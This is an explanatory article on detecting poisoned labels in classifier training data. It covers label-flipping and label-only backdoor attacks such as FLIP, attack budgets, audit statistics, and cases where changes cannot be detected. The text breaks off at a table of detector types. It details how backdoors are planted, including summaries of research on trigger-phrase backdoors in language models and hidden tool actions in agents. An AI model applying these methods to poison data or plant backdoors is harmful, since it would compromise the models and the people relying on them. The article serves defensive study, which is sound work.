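# Detecting Poisoned Labels in Training Data: Methods, Guarantees and Limits

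## What poisoned labels are and what a detector is asked to do

Label poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone deliberately changes labels in a training set to wrong values. It targets supervised classification, in which an algorithm uses inputs labeled by class to learn a rule for classifying new inputs. For example, in a set of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", an attacker might relabel some of the dogs as cats without changing the photographs themselves. A model trained on this set may then mistake dogs for cats, either in general or only when a photograph contains a mark the attacker chose.

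A *poisoned label* is a training label that an attacker has changed to a wrong value. Annotators also produce wrong labels by mistake, such as labeling a terrier as a cat, and the dataset usually contains nothing that distinguishes these from poisoned labels. Detectors therefore look for wrong labels of any origin. The basic quantity is the *corrupted fraction* ρ, the share of training labels that are wrong.

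Wrong labels do harm because most learning algorithms treat every label as correct. The textbook rule, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels from a fixed collection of candidates. If a dog is labelled "cat", ERM counts an error against every candidate that recognises the dog.

### Who supplies the labels

The people who train a model often don't label its data themselves. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes two arrangements that give a stranger control over the labels but not over the images. The first is crowdsourcing, which was used for ImageNet, a standard image collection. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled its more than 14 million images by hand. The workers are anonymous, and honest ones also make mistakes, so a colluding group's false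 labels can pass for honest errors. The second is *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the predictions of an existing one, the teacher, so whoever supplies the teacher controls the labels.

Users of a product label data too, for instance when they tell a mail service whether a message is spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off the Gmail filter by reporting massive amounts of ordinary spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

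Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it correctly classifies a curated "golden dataset". This is a kind of *trusted data*, examples whose labels the defender knows to be correct. None of these measures identifies the false reports, which is harder.

### Attacks on labels and attacks on inputs

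NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses *data poisoning* for any attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples. In label flipping, a special case, the attacker controls only the labels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, built an attack that tries each possible flip, retrains the classifier, keeps the flip that most worsens its performance on a separate set of examples, and repeats. Flipping 20% of the labels this way multiplied the error of a linear classifier by 2.8, 4.5 and 6.0 on three small datasets.

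Other attacks alter the inputs, so checking the labels may reveal nothing. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes mail filter useless. According to NIST, the adversary wrote spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate mail, which led the filter to reject legitimate mail too. Those messages were correctly labeled as spam. NIST uses the term *clean-label poisoning* for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels.

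A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour planted in a model, and its *trigger* is the input pattern that sets it off. Usually the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them as a target class, so that the model learns to associate the patch with that class. Backdoor attacks used to rely on altered inputs like these, so a defender who had collected the images personally could feel safe.

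Jha and colleagues showed otherwise with an attack called FLIP, which changes only labels. The attacker first trains a model on conventionally backdoored images and records how its parameters move. The attacker then searches for labels on the *clean* images such that a training step with those labels moves the parameters in nearly the same way, and flips the labels for which the search points most strongly to a wrong class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, flipping 1,000 of the 50,000 labels made the model put 99.4% of test images with the trigger into the class the attacker wanted, a share called the *attack success rate*. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%.

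Distillation can block a conventional backdoor, but not a variant of FLIP that deliberately crafts the teacher's labels. Jha and colleagues found that a conventional backdoor worked 99.8% of the time in the teacher but only 0.2% of the time in students trained on its labels for clean images. A label-only attacker still has to present the trigger when the model is in use. FLIP also requires the attacker to have copies of training images, because it searches for labels to fit those images, but the attacker never has to alter the images that the victim trains on. Jha and colleagues report that the attack still works when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the training data.

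### Random, bounded and adversarial noise

Theory describes wrong labels through *noise models*, which are assumptions about how the errors arise. The mildest is *random label noise*: every label flips independently with the same probability ρ, below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why ERM survives it. Suppose a classifier gets a share r of inputs wrong. It disagrees with the given label when it errs and the label is right, which has probability r(1 − ρ), or when it is correct and the label has flipped, which has probability (1 − r)ρ. The sum is

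disagreement = ρ + r(1 − 2ρ).

Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels. But noise shrinks the differences in disagreement between classifiers. At ρ = 0.3, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels and one with 10% error disagrees with 34%, so ERM has to detect a gap of four points instead of ten. In Diochnos's bound, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is a factor of 6.25 at ρ = 0.3.

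Under *bounded label noise*, also called Massart noise, the flip probability varies with the input but stays below a limit that is less than one half. The label of a blurred photograph of a terrier might flip 40% of the time, and that of a sharp one 1%. The true label is still the more likely one for every photograph, so a perfect classifier still has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. But the noise can change how imperfect classifiers rank, because an error on a blurred photograph adds less to the expected disagreement than an error on a sharp one.

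*Adversarial label noise* means label flips that an attacker chooses freely within a *budget*, the largest number or fraction of labels the attacker is assumed able to change. Diochnos would not call this noise, because the adversary selects the examples and has a budget fixed in advance, whereas in a noise process chance decides which examples can be changed.

How the corrupted examples are chosen matters more than whether the corruption is malicious. Diochnos considers an intermediate model in which a coin toss determines which labels the adversary may flip, and the adversary decides whether to flip them. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) needs no more examples in this model than under random noise, because each label the adversary leaves unflipped gives the true classifier one fewer disagreement with the training labels, and gives any other classifier at most one fewer.

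An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than random flips at the same rate. Suppose the candidate classifiers must give one label to all photographs of the same breed, and dachshunds make up 10% of the set. An attacker who flips slightly more than half of the dachshund labels to "cat", or just over 5% of the whole set, makes "cat" the majority label for dachshunds, and ERM then gets every dachshund wrong. Random flips at 5% would leave a correct majority in any large group. Diochnos proves a result of this form for a class of Boolean functions, where a budget slightly above ε/2 can force an error of at least ε. The attack also makes detection harder, because the honest dachshund labels are now the minority and look like the mistakes.

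### Three questions for a detector

A *detector* is a procedure for determining whether a dataset is poisoned, how many of its labels are wrong, or which ones are wrong. These are separate problems, and solving one does not necessarily solve another.

A detector may be asked only whether the set is poisoned. A yes or no is enough to refuse a delivery of labels or to order a second round of annotation. One formal approach tests whether the data fit an assumed noise model, as *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) does for Massart noise. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives two guarantees for such a test. If the test accepts, the learner returns a classifier with proof that its error is close to the best possible, and the test is very unlikely to reject data that satisfy the assumptions. Rejection is therefore evidence that some assumption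 fails, though that assumption may concern the inputs rather than the labels. Accepted data can still contain many wrong labels, because Massart noise permits them.

*How many labels are wrong?* Under random noise, the formula above can help estimate this. If one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, then r = 0 and its disagreement rate is exactly ρ, so with enough data the lowest disagreement rate that ERM finds is an estimate of ρ. A detector can count the wrong labels accurately even when it is poor at identifying them. If it flags a hundred correct labels and misses a hundred wrong ones, the total is unchanged.

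A detector meant to find which labels are wrong usually outputs a suspicion score for each example and a rule for acting on it. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, set out a demanding but realistic version of the task. The defender has the images and their labels, but no trusted data, no knowledge of the trigger, and no sign that an attack took place. One detector they study represents each image as a list of numbers, finds its nearest neighbours, and scores it by the share of neighbours with a different label. If the cut-off is one half, the defender deletes every example whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours. The older method of Paudice and colleagues is similar but replaces the suspect label with the most common label among the neighbours. Neither method's ranking shows whether an attack took place, because some example will rank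 as most suspicious even in an untouched dataset.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

If three out of ten photographs have wrong labels, the fraction of wrong labels is ρ = 0.3. A detector gives each photograph a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags those with scores above 0.5.

| Photograph | Shows | Label | Score | Flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | cat | 0.95 | yes | caught |
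| B | cat | cat | 0.80 | yes | false alarm |
| C | cat | dog | 0.70 | yes | caught |
| D | dog | dog | 0.60 | yes | false alarm |
| E | cat | cat | 0.40 | no | correctly kept |
| F | dog | cat | 0.30 | no | miss |
| G | dog | dog | 0.20 | no | correctly kept |
| H | cat | cat | 0.15 | no | correctly kept |
| I | dog | dog | 0.10 | no | correctly kept |
| J | cat | cat | 0.05 | no | correctly kept |

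*Precision* is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here two of four, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, here two of three, or 67%. Changing the cut-off can raise one and lower the other. At 0.25, the detector would also flag E and F. F's label is wrong and E's is correct, so recall would rise to 100% and precision would stay at 50%. At 0.9, the detector would flag only A, so precision would be 100% and recall 33%.

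*AUROC* measures the quality of the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Three wrong and seven right labels make 21 pairs. A outranks all seven right labels, C outranks six and F outranks four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

Precision depends heavily on how common wrong labels are, but AUROC does not. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong labels and raises a false alarm on 5% of right ones. In a set of 50,000 labels where a fraction ρ = 0.3 are wrong, it flags 13,500 wrong labels and 1,750 right ones, a precision of 89%. With ρ = 0.03, the same detector flags 1,350 wrong labels and 2,425 right ones, so precision drops to 36% and most of the data it deletes is good. Attacks like FLIP operate at the low end of this range of ρ.

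### How a wrong label affects learning

Most detectors of individual labels rely on the idea that a wrong label contradicts what similar examples imply. A network trained on many dogs labelled "dog" will tend to classify photograph A as a dog, whatever its label. To reproduce the label "cat", the network must make an exception for that one image, which is what *memorising* means here. The exception tends to come late in training and can spoil predictions for new photographs that resemble A.

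Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured this sequence on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, after replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones. After five epochs, or passes through the data, their network predicted the *true* digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. Memorisation began around epoch 11 and was half complete by epoch 18. By epoch 200, the network reproduced about 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images had fallen from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5%. Between epochs 5 and 11, the labels that differed from the network's predictions were therefore a fairly good list of the errors, which is why how late a network learns a label can serve as a suspicion score.

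Networks sometimes fit wrong labels before correct ones, however. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around at 113) with some answers replaced at random, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the right ones. A similar order appeared on MNIST. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, where every update uses the whole dataset, and suggest that wrong labels can then receive a larger correction per example. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256, so each of their epochs contained more than 230 updates, while a full-batch epoch contains one. The two results may therefore describe different stretches of training.

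The wrong labels in both experiments were also random, so the network had to memorise each one more or less separately. FLIP instead selects labels to flip so that together they steer training, and a network may learn what those flips have in common much as it learns any other regularity in the data.

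## Stating how many labels the attacker could have changed

A detector can have guarantees only if ρ is limited. Otherwise, an attacker could relabel every dog as a cat and every cat as a dog, and the resulting dataset would be perfectly consistent. The defender therefore has to state a budget before choosing a method. The budget's unit matters almost as much as its size, because a limit that rules out one kind of attack can leave another easy to carry out.

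### Forms of the assumption

The usual form is a known upper bound. The defender doesn't know ρ but is confident that it does not exceed some value ρ_b. Diochnos gives the price of this assumption for ERM under random noise. To pick a classifier with error below ε from a collection of |H| candidates, one of them perfect, and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ_b)²) examples.

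The formula uses the bound on ρ rather than the true ρ, so a higher bound requires more examples. With 1,000 candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, a bound of 5% requires about 10,500 examples and a bound of 40% about 212,000, even if the true ρ is 5% in both cases. A bound below the true ρ requires fewer examples, but the guarantee no longer holds. A defender can estimate a safe bound from the labels themselves, as a later section explains, but that estimate relies on the flips being random.

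A weaker assumption is that ρ is below one half. With two classes and random flips, the labels carry no information at one half, and above it the wrong label is more common than the right one. With ten classes the limit can be higher. If 60% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, each wrong class gets under 7% of the labels and the right one still gets 40%. An attacker has no reason to spread the errors, though, and relabeling just over half of the dogs as cats is enough to make "cat" the majority label for dogs.

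The limit can also apply to parts of the data. Massart noise is the strict version because its limit holds for every input, which rules out the attack on dachshund labels in the previous section. A limit for each class is easier to state and check but protects less, because an attacker who may flip 10% of the dog labels can still use all of those flips on dachshunds.

Finally, the budget can be a fixed count, such as 500 labels. For a dataset of known size, this is equivalent to stating a fraction, but that fraction shrinks as the dataset grows.

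### Why one overall figure misleads

An attacker who can change a fraction ρ of all labels can concentrate the changes on a group that makes up a fraction π of the data. The share of wrong labels in that group is then ρ/π, or 100% if ρ is larger than π. For example, CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small photographs, has 100 classes of 500 images each, so even a limit of 1% overall lets an attacker change every label in any one class.

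The group can be a single input. Theorists call an attack *instance-targeted* when the attacker knows which test example the model will classify and changes the training set to make the model get it wrong. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) compares this attacker with one who wants general damage, when each can change one training example in a thousand. Learning remains possible for practical purposes against the general attacker, but any method that learns linear classifiers well from clean data can be wrong almost every time against the targeted one, once the dataset is large enough. In a dataset of ten million examples, the targeted attacker can change 10,000 of them to affect one prediction.

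The attacker in that work may replace whole examples, so the negative result does not automatically apply to an attacker who can change only labels. Positive results do apply, because changing a label is one way of changing an example. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) recounts a positive result that whatever was learnable without an attack remains learnable under a targeted one, if the fraction of examples the attacker can change shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. When no candidate classifier is perfect, the learner has to use randomness. Against any deterministic learner, an attacker who changes a fraction on the order of 1/√n of the examples, where n is the number of examples, can push the error close to 100%. For a million examples, 1/√n is 0.1%.

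### What different goals cost

General damage requires changing more labels than any other goal. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 of the MNIST digits after giving randomly chosen images a random wrong label. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, started at 90.05% accuracy and lost 2.40 percentage points when 5% of the labels were wrong (400 flips), 4.15 points at 10% and 7.05 points at 20%. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost between 0.35 and 0.75 points over the same range. Those losses amount to only 7 to 15 extra mistakes on a test set of 2,000 images, and they did not rise steadily as more labels were flipped, so they could be due to chance.

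These flips were random, and chosen flips do more harm. At a rate of 20%, the random flips multiplied the error of logistic regression by 1.7, while the attack by Paudice and colleagues multiplied the error of a linear classifier by at least 2.8. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough. General damage also tends to reveal the attack. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), victims may notice the abnormal test errors, though only after they have paid for the training.

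Making a model fail on one class takes far fewer flips and can leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) studied a network that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen training trucks as cars, which is 0.5% of all recordings but 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Over three training runs, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

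A short calculation shows why overall accuracy is a poor alarm. Let π_c be the share of class c in the test set and a_c the model's accuracy on that class. Then

overall accuracy = Σ π_c a_c.

If an attack lowers the accuracy on one class t from a_t to a_t′ and does not lower it on the others, the loss is

π_t (a_t − a_t′) ≤ π_t,

because accuracy on a class cannot fall by more than 100%. Losing every truck costs at most 2.7 points. The bound holds for any kind of model, as Dahme points out, but it does need the damage to stay within the class. A model that learns to call trucks cars might start to make the same mistake with buses.

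The experiment is weaker evidence than the calculation. Had the clean model recognised nearly all the trucks, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but Dahme measured no loss at all. Either the clean model was already getting many trucks wrong, or the poisoned one improved on something else. The test set was also small, since one of the reported rates, 94.87%, is 37 out of 39. Doubling the flips to 96 did not raise the success rate, and the row for the highest rate lists 192 flipped trucks, more than the training set contained. The experiment therefore doesn't establish 48 flips as a precise threshold. If the result holds up, a correct majority within a class is not enough to protect it, even though 74% of the training trucks still had the right label. Dahme's explanation is that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to learn what a truck sounds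 like.

Planting a backdoor takes more planning, and with FLIP, the label-only attack from the previous section, the number of flips needed depends heavily on the trigger. Jha and colleagues measured these attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with a standard image network called ResNet-32:

| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | Faint wave across the image | Small patch in each corner | Three altered pixels |
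|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The attack's success also depends on the victim's model. Flips designed for ResNet-32 reached 98% success on the related ResNet-18 with 1,500 labels, but only 40% when the victim retrained just the last layer of a large pretrained network. Dey and Islam repeated the attack with the wave trigger and 1,500 flips and got 99.7%. With a patch in a single corner they got only 32.4%, so a budget based on one trigger is a poor guide to the budget for another.

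FLIP does leave a trace in the labels. When the aim was to have trucks with the trigger classified as deer, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on images of trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so although ρ is 3% overall, 26% of the trucks are mislabelled, and roughly a fifth of the images labelled "deer" show something else. When the aim was to have dogs classified as cats, 1,416 flips were on dogs and 1,499 changed the label to "cat".

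FLIP does not require this concentration. It ranks all the training images together and gives each chosen image the wrong label that scores best in its search. In the truck attack, 203 flips were to images from other classes, and 291 assigned labels other than "deer". A budget that assumes a single source class and a single target class would exclude those flips. A detector can still look for the unevenness, and a later section reports how well defences against FLIP work once the victim retrains.

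### Fraction or count

All the budgets so far come from datasets of fixed size, where a count can be converted directly to a fraction. Work on language models has distinguished the two. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

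The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

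In this experiment, the attacker wrote entire poisoned documents, including the trigger, and the models were learning to continue text rather than classify inputs. The result therefore does not show that 250 flipped labels can plant a backdoor in any classifier. In the table above, 300 flipped labels gave a success rate of 95.3% with one trigger and 6.0% with another.

The number of poisoned documents needed stays constant probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Adding more clean text therefore adds almost no counterexamples, and the poisoned share of texts with the trigger stays near 100% however large the dataset becomes. The trigger's rarity also explains why this result is consistent with the theorem that learning survives a vanishing fraction of changes. The theorem assumes that the test example comes from the same source as the clean data, and an input with a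 planted trigger does not.

Label flips without a trigger in the training set are different. In the dachshund attack, the fraction of flipped labels matters, because twice as many honest dachshund labels would require twice as many flips. FLIP falls somewhere between the two cases. Its trigger never appears in the training images, and thousands of correctly labelled trucks counteract the flipped ones, which suggests that more clean data should weaken the attack. But the CIFAR-10 results don't show whether it does, because they vary the number of flips and keep the number of images fixed.

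Later experiments on language models support stating the budget as a number of examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in a model able to use software tools. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Close to the threshold, the outcome also depended on the random seed, so a budget just below a published minimum offers little safety. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that some backdoors do, in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but with 0.1% of the data poisoned. That is hundreds of times the share that 250 documents make up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

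Adding clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of those last four digits, the network classified 9.8% of them as sevens. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. This made the wrong labels a much smaller share of the data, but the rate rose to 60.5%. In the original set, low digits and the patch always occurred together, so the network could probably attribute the label "7" to the digit. With correctly labelled low digits in the data, it would then have had to rely on the patch.

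This attacker changed the images as well as the labels. Even so, a defender worried about backdoors should state the budget as a number of labels and keep that number when the dataset grows, including when they add data to dilute a suspect dataset.

### Justifying a budget from access

Published attacks show how many labels an attacker needs to flip. The number an attacker can flip depends on who had access to the labels, which a defender can investigate.

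Crowdsourcing is the easiest case to reason about. Suppose 200 annotators each supply 0.5% of the labels, and the defender judges that no more than four would collude. Then ρ is at most 2%, plus whatever honest mistakes the others make. The weak point is the estimate of four, because one person may hold several accounts on an anonymous marketplace, and capping the labels per account doesn't limit how many that person can supply.

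How the items are assigned also matters. If annotators can choose their own, four colluders in Dahme's setting could use 2% of the training labels, about 134, entirely on trucks and relabel nearly three quarters of them. If the defender assigns the recordings at random, the same four will receive, on average, three or four trucks in total. Random assignment is close to Diochnos's intermediate model, in which chance determines which labels the adversary may change. It turns an overall limit into an approximate limit for every group that is not too small.

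Collecting three labels per item and taking the majority lowers the attacker's budget further. If a fraction f of the annotators collude and items are assigned at random, the colluders hold at least two of the three votes on a fraction 3f² − 2f³ of the items. For f = 2% that is 0.12%, or about 59 items in 50,000. Mistakes by honest annotators raise this number, because one colluding vote is then sometimes enough to change the label.

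None of this helps a developer who trains on another model's predictions, because a single party supplies every label. It doesn't help against someone who can edit the files either, because they could change any number of labels. Dahme lists the places where a label could change between annotation and training, including the annotation tables and the files that divide the data into training and test sets. Dahme proposes a signed cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which no longer matches if anyone alters a label afterwards. The developer can then leave later edits out of the attacker's budget, but the fingerprint doesn't reveal labels that were already wrong when someone signed it.

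The defender can check the estimate by drawing k labels at random and having trusted experts redo them. If a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no error is (1 − ρ)^k. For ρ = 1% and k = 300, that chance is just under 5%, so if the experts find no error in 300 labels, the defender can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the dataset's labels are wrong. In a dataset of 50,000, that could still be 500 flipped labels. With that many flips, FLIP succeeded 87.2% of the time using the wave trigger and 99.6% using the corner patches. Finding no error in 1,000 labels would lower the limit to 0.3%, or 150 flips.

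Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the sample sizes in Diochnos, covers the case where the audit finds errors. Checking k = ln(2/δ)/(2ξ²) labels gives an estimate within ξ of the true ρ with probability 1 − δ. An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 labels. When errors are rare, an exact binomial calculation needs far fewer.

Honest mistakes increase the number of changed labels that an audit can't rule out. Suppose the experts find 20 wrong labels in a sample of 1,000. The binomial limit on ρ is then about 2.9%, or 1,450 labels in 50,000, which is nearly the number that FLIP used. All of these errors could be honest mistakes, but the budget has to include every one unless the defender has other evidence about the honest error rate.

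Auditing class by class can also mislead, because the defender can sort items only by the label they carry. Dahme's attack relabelled 48 trucks as "car", so checking every recording labelled "truck" would find none of them. They make up 0.8% of the roughly 5,700 recordings labelled "car". If the defender audits 300 of the recordings labelled "car" and finds no errors, they can claim that at most 1% of the "car" labels, or 57, are wrong. But all 57 could be trucks, and only 134 recordings are still labelled "truck". The 1% limit therefore allows 30% of the trucks to be mislabelled, more than the 26% in Dahme's attack.

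## Finding out whether the changes can be detected at all

Even if an attacker can change only a limited number of labels, the changes may leave no trace. The poisoned dataset can be identical to one that honest annotators would have produced under a slightly different labeling rule. In that case, no analysis of the dataset alone can reveal the attack.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is "positive" for any number above 0.50. An attacker who can change 3% of the labels relabels every input between 0.50 and 0.53 as negative, which is about 300 flips in a set of 10,000 examples. The labels now switch from negative to positive at 0.53, exactly as they would if honest annotators had labeled the same inputs and the true threshold had been 0.53.

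No label in this set looks odd. The input 0.51 sits among hundreds of other negatives, so a detector that compares labels with those of their neighbours finds no mismatch. The threshold 0.53 fits every label, so a network has no exceptions to memorise and ERM finds a rule with no disagreements. The estimate of ρ based on that rule's disagreement rate is therefore zero, although the true value is 3%.

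The argument works for any two rules f and g that the defender considers possible. Let d be the share of inputs on which they disagree. If f is true and d is at most ρ, the attacker can relabel all the inputs on which they disagree to match g. The defender then receives the same data as if g were true and nobody had attacked. A detector that uses only the data must therefore raise the alarm with the same probability p in both cases. It misses the attack with probability 1 − p and raises a false alarm with probability p, so the two error rates add up to 100%, as they would for a coin toss, however much data or computing power the defender has.

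The number of inputs between 0.50 and 0.53 varies from sample to sample and exceeds 300 about half the time. An attacker who may change at most 300 labels can therefore choose a slightly narrower region, such as 0.50 to 0.526, which contains more than 300 of the 10,000 inputs less than 1% of the time.

With half the budget, an attacker can hide which labels are wrong, but not the fact that some are wrong. Suppose the attacker relabels a random half of the inputs between 0.50 and 0.53, so that the region contains an even mixture of positives and negatives. The same mixture would arise if the true threshold were 0.53 and the attacker had relabelled a random half of the region as positive. If honest annotators make no mistakes, the defender can tell that some labels are wrong and even how many, because about 150 are wrong in either case. But the defender can't tell from the data whether the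 wrong labels are the positives or the negatives.

Learning an accurate rule is easier here than detecting the changes. The threshold 0.515 is wrong on only 1.5% of inputs, whichever rule is true. A later section covers what learners can guarantee in general.

### What breaks the tie

The two worlds differ only in their true labels, so the defender needs information about those labels that the attacker could not alter.

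Trusted data is the most direct source of evidence. If the true threshold is 0.50, any trusted example between 0.50 and 0.53 has a positive label, which contradicts the training set. By the same calculation as for an audit, 99 randomly drawn trusted examples have a 95% chance of including at least one from a region containing 3% of inputs, but a region containing 0.1% requires about 3,000. A defender who can choose which inputs to check needs only one true label, for an input just below 0.53. This is harder with photographs, because experts often disagree about cases near a boundary, and the attacker could have moved the boundary in many places.

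In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that it is realistic to assume a small trusted set, since some sources restrict who can post and are therefore more trustworthy. With trusted examples equal to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, their defences stopped every data-poisoning attack they tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. However, the attacks altered images, and the defences detected or repaired backdoors in the trained model. The experiments therefore don't show that a small trusted set can be used to identify flipped labels.

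Prior knowledge of the rule can also be enough to detect the changes. If the label records whether a measurement exceeds a published limit, the defender knows where the threshold has to be. If the defender knows only that half of all inputs are positive, about 3,000 labels are enough to tell that rate from the 47% in the attacked set, with a 5% chance of error either way. This check is easier to evade when inputs have more than one dimension, because the attacker can tilt the boundary instead of shifting it and flip equal numbers of labels in each direction, which leaves the share of positives unchanged.

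The last source is provenance, a record of who supplied each label and when. If a few colluding annotators flipped labels, the threshold can still be found at 0.50 from everyone else's labels. This works only if some honest labels remain in the region, which is another reason to assign items to annotators at random. If someone edited the finished file, knowing who the annotators were doesn't help, but a copy from before the edit would.

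### Attackers who can also change the inputs

Theorists use the same reasoning, which they call the *method of induced distributions*, to prove that learning is impossible under some kinds of corruption. The attacker makes the data follow a single distribution that is equally compatible with two rules. Diochnos gives a proof, based on a theorem by Kearns and Li, for an attacker who has probability ρ of being allowed to replace each example's input as well as its label.

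The proof needs only two inputs. A common one makes up a share 1 − ε of honest data and a rare one makes up ε. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one, so a classifier that gets the rare input wrong has an error of at least ε. Whenever the attacker may act, they replace the example with the rare input and the wrong label. The learner then receives these examples:

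| Example | Frequency | With ε = 10% and ρ = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Common input, right label | (1 − ρ)(1 − ε) | 81.8% |
| Rare input, right label | (1 − ρ)ε | 9.1% |
| Rare input, wrong label | ρ | 9.1% |

The last two frequencies are equal when (1 − ρ)ε = ρ, which gives

ρ = ε/(1 + ε).

At this value of ρ, the rare input appears equally often with each label, and the data look the same whichever rule is true. A learner that is likely to choose the right label under one rule is equally likely to choose the wrong one under the other. The learner therefore cannot guarantee an error below ε, however many examples it gets. A higher ρ doesn't help the learner, because the attacker can leave the surplus examples unchanged.

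An attacker who can change only labels can do better or worse than this, depending on whether they choose which examples to change. If they do, they can flip half of the rare input's labels, as in the dachshund attack, by changing only 5% of the data. If the examples are chosen at random, flipping labels at a rate below one half fails, but an attacker who can also change inputs can succeed by turning common inputs into extra copies of the rare one. This raises the rare input's share of the data from 10% to 18.2%, so a defender who knows how common it should be can notice the excess, but can't tell which of its labels are wrong. Flipping labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so a test that uses only the inputs can't detect it.

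Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in photographs in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could have the same effect without any attacker. Some natural features already work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

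Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Many defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The method Khaddaj and colleagues propose assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's predictions most. They argue that if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger. The method flags the training examples that contain the strongest feature, so it cannot work directly against FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, because no training image contains FLIP's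 trigger.

### Detectors with different amounts of knowledge

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked how much information a detector needs. In their model, a coin toss decides whether a training set of N examples, each an input with its label, is clean or poisoned. In a poisoned set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution with probability ρ and from the clean distribution otherwise. The detector's error is the chance that it gives the wrong answer, so guessing has an error of 50%.

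| Detector | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | the trained model and some clean examples |
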